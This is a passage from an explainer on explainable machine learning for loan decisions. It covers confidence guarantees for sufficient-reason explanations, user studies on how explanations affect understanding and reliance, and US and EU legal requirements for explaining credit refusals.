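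This comparison takes more computation. We can check an ordinary sufficient reason by looking for one counterexample. To check that no broader reason exists, we have to look for counterexamples to each of the other candidates, which is a harder type of problem in the worst case. Both checks become manageable if we use a sample of cases, but the guarantee again holds only for that sample.

The bank also has to be sure that the combinations it excludes are impossible. If it leaves out people with no income and a debt of 50 because none has ever applied, its explanations may be false once such a person applies.

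### Check the least confident case

A sufficient reason guarantees the class, but the classifier may give that class a much lower probability for some of the people the reason covers than for the applicant. In the logistic regression example, the applicant had a repayment probability of 0.73, and their income of 60 and debt of 10 guaranteed approval. Someone with the same income and debt who has just started a job has a score of 0.2, or a probability of 0.55. The reason therefore guarantees a probability of at least 0.55. Widening it to "income at least 56 and debt at most 10" reduces the lowest possible score to 0 and the guaranteed probability to 0.50.

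In *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) define a reason's minimum confidence threshold as the score closest to the cut-off among all the inputs it covers. To find a reason with a stronger guarantee, they remove features one at a time as usual, but only if this threshold stays at or beyond a chosen level. That level can't be further from the cut-off than the applicant's own score, because the reason always covers the applicant. If the bank wants a guarantee of at least 0.60 for the loan applicant, the reason must also include years in the job.

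They tested the method on boosted trees, which score an input by adding the outputs of many small trees. A solver finds the worst score any covered input can get. The table shows averages over 100 positive-class predictions in each data set. For the stronger reasons, every covered input had to keep at least half of the original score, measured in log-odds.

| Data set | Features | Confidence in the case explained | Ordinary reason: guaranteed confidence | Ordinary reason: length | Stronger reason: guaranteed confidence | Stronger reason: length |
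|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 10 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 3.52 | 0.77 | 4.38 |
| Adult | 14 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 4.86 | 0.79 | 5.60 |
| Mushroom | 22 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 3.30 | 0.97 | 6.03 |
| Spambase | 57 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 13.25 | 0.83 | 17.45 |

Ordinary reasons often guaranteed little more than a 50% chance, even when the model was nearly certain about the case itself. The stronger reasons needed between 0.7 and 4.2 more features on average. For Adult, less than one extra feature raised the guarantee from 0.58 to 0.79, which seems worthwhile. For Spambase, a reader who already has 13 conditions to check would have to check four more.

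The model classified one person in the Adult data with a confidence of 0.98, but the five features in the ordinary reason guaranteed a confidence of only 0.51. A reason with six features guaranteed 0.89. It dropped age and occupation and added marital status, working hours and capital losses. Chagas and colleagues therefore recompute the reason from scratch instead of adding features to the old one. In 1% to 34% of cases, depending on the data set and class, they found a reason with a stronger guarantee and no extra features.

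These figures measure the model's confidence. A guarantee of 0.89 means that the model gives everyone covered by the reason at least a 0.89 probability of belonging to the class, not that 89% of them do. The bank has to compare the probabilities with real outcomes before treating them as a measure of risk.

### What people do with the explanation

A rule that passes all these tests may still not help its reader. User studies measure understanding, trust and correct decisions, and improving one does not ensure that the others improve.

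van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, asked healthy volunteers to imagine that they had diabetes and to choose a higher or lower insulin dose than usual. An invented system advised them and gave a rule, two similar past situations or no explanation. One group of 45 people took a test of understanding. Another 45 made decisions with a system that was right two thirds of the time.

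In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications. Some had no help, and some saw only a random forest's prediction with its confidence and overall accuracy. The rest also saw one type of explanation: the three nearest past cases, SHAP feature weights, an Anchors rule or three counterfactuals.

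In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) had 236 people estimate house prices with the help of a model. The model gave feature weights, a counterfactual with exact values, a counterfactual with ranges, or no explanation.

| Task | Understanding | Trust and reliance | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin doses | Rules helped people name the decisive factor, but neither rules nor examples helped them predict new advice | Rules and examples both made people follow the advice more often | No significant difference |
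| Loans | People rated counterfactuals harder to understand than feature weights | People agreed with the model more often when it showed high confidence | No significant difference in the planned test |
| House prices | No form helped people predict the model's estimates | Only ranges increased reliance, compared with no explanation | Only ranges reduced errors, compared with no explanation |

In the insulin experiments, the type of explanation accounted for 41% of the variation in how well people named the decisive factor and 36% in how often they followed the advice. It accounted for only 8% of the variation in how often they made correct decisions, which could be due to chance. With 15 people in each group, these figures are rough, and a small benefit for decisions could have gone unnoticed. People's ratings of their own understanding did not correlate with their test results, so a bank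 that asks customers whether an explanation was clear learns little about whether they understood it.

In the loan experiment, people who saw counterfactuals made more accurate decisions, though this result appeared only in an analysis the researchers had not planned. The estimates suggest that the gain came mainly from loans where the model was wrong. Counterfactuals may therefore have helped people more than the other forms of explanation did, even though people found them hard to understand.

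Cau and Spano also found that a confidence figure can strongly influence people. The odds that people agreed with the model were about 3.4 times as high when it showed high confidence as when it showed low confidence. Yet the researchers had chosen the eight loans so that the model was right on only two of the four with high confidence and on three of the four with low confidence. If a bank adds a confidence guarantee to its explanations, it should expect people to rely on it and make sure that the guarantee holds.

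Röber and colleagues' results do not establish their conclusion that ranges are superior to the other forms. Ranges did significantly better than no explanation, and exact counterfactuals narrowly missed significance in the same comparison, but the differences between the types of explanation were not significant. Part of the benefit may also have come from people relying on the model rather than understanding it. People who followed the model generally made smaller errors than those who relied on their own judgment, and ranges made people follow it more often. When the researchers hid three of the ten features, the effect on reliance disappeared.

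When studies ask people for their opinions, people tend to favour rules. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025), participants rated rules more satisfying and easier to understand than feature weights or counterfactuals, but no form of explanation significantly affected their confidence in their decisions. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) found that charts, rules and plain language all raised scores on a trust questionnaire. Neither result shows that people made better decisions.

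Layout also matters when explaining a whole model. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011) compared decision trees, ordinary rules, rules with weighted sums and decision tables, which list combinations of conditions with the resulting class. Users answered questions more accurately, quickly and confidently with tables, and preferred them. A bank could therefore give its staff the four rules of the loan tree as a table, even if each applicant receives only one rule as a sentence.

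The review *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) notes that user studies often give inconsistent results, so a bank should test its explanations with its own staff. It can measure understanding by showing staff some decisions with explanations, then asking them to predict the classifier's decisions on new applicants. To measure whether staff make better decisions, the bank has to include cases the classifier got wrong and count how often staff notice. If every prediction in the test were correct, staff who accepted them all without checking would get a perfect score.

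### What a refused applicant is owed

If a US lender refuses someone credit, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles them to a statement of the specific, principal reasons. The lender can't simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or meet its internal standards. The official commentary adds that the reasons must be factors the lender actually considered or scored, and that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

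The commentary describes acceptable ways to choose the principal reasons from a scoring system. One is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average points of people who scored at or just above the cut-off, and to report the largest shortfalls. For example, an applicant assessed with the logistic regression score might earn 30, owe 30 and have 2 years in the job, while people who only just passed earn 50, owe 15 and have 4 years on average.

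| Feature | Refused applicant | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 30 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Income | 30 | 50 | 1.0 |
| Years in the job | 2 | 4 | 0.4 |

The notice would list debt first and income second. A sufficient reason would be much less useful, because no two of this person's values guarantee a rejection. With a debt of 30 and 2 years in the job, for example, an income of 100 would still lead to approval. The only sufficient reason is the whole application, which does not show the applicant what mattered most.

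The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people subject to automated decisions a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. The Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on February 27, 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. A company that claims the information contains trade secrets must give it to the supervisory authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' rights.

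The Court also suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and giving ranges makes it more informative. The bank could tell the refused applicant, "With your current income and time in the job, we would have approved you with a debt of 1 or less. With an income of 58, we would have approved you with a debt of up to 15."

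Neither American nor European law prescribes a technique, so judging which form of explanation suits each is partly interpretation. A short list such as "debt, income" fits the American notice well, but is probably not enough in Europe because it does not show how those data led to the refusal. A full tree path is risky in the United States because it may list low debt as a reason for the refusal when low debt did not cause it. Similar past cases suit neither system because they do not tell the applicant which features mattered.

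Regulation B requires the explanation to give the factors that the lender actually used, and the Court requires the principles actually applied. Approximate rules risk failing both requirements, because a rule from a surrogate model may name features that the real classifier ignores. The bank should at least check that changing each named feature affects the classifier's score for the refused applicant.
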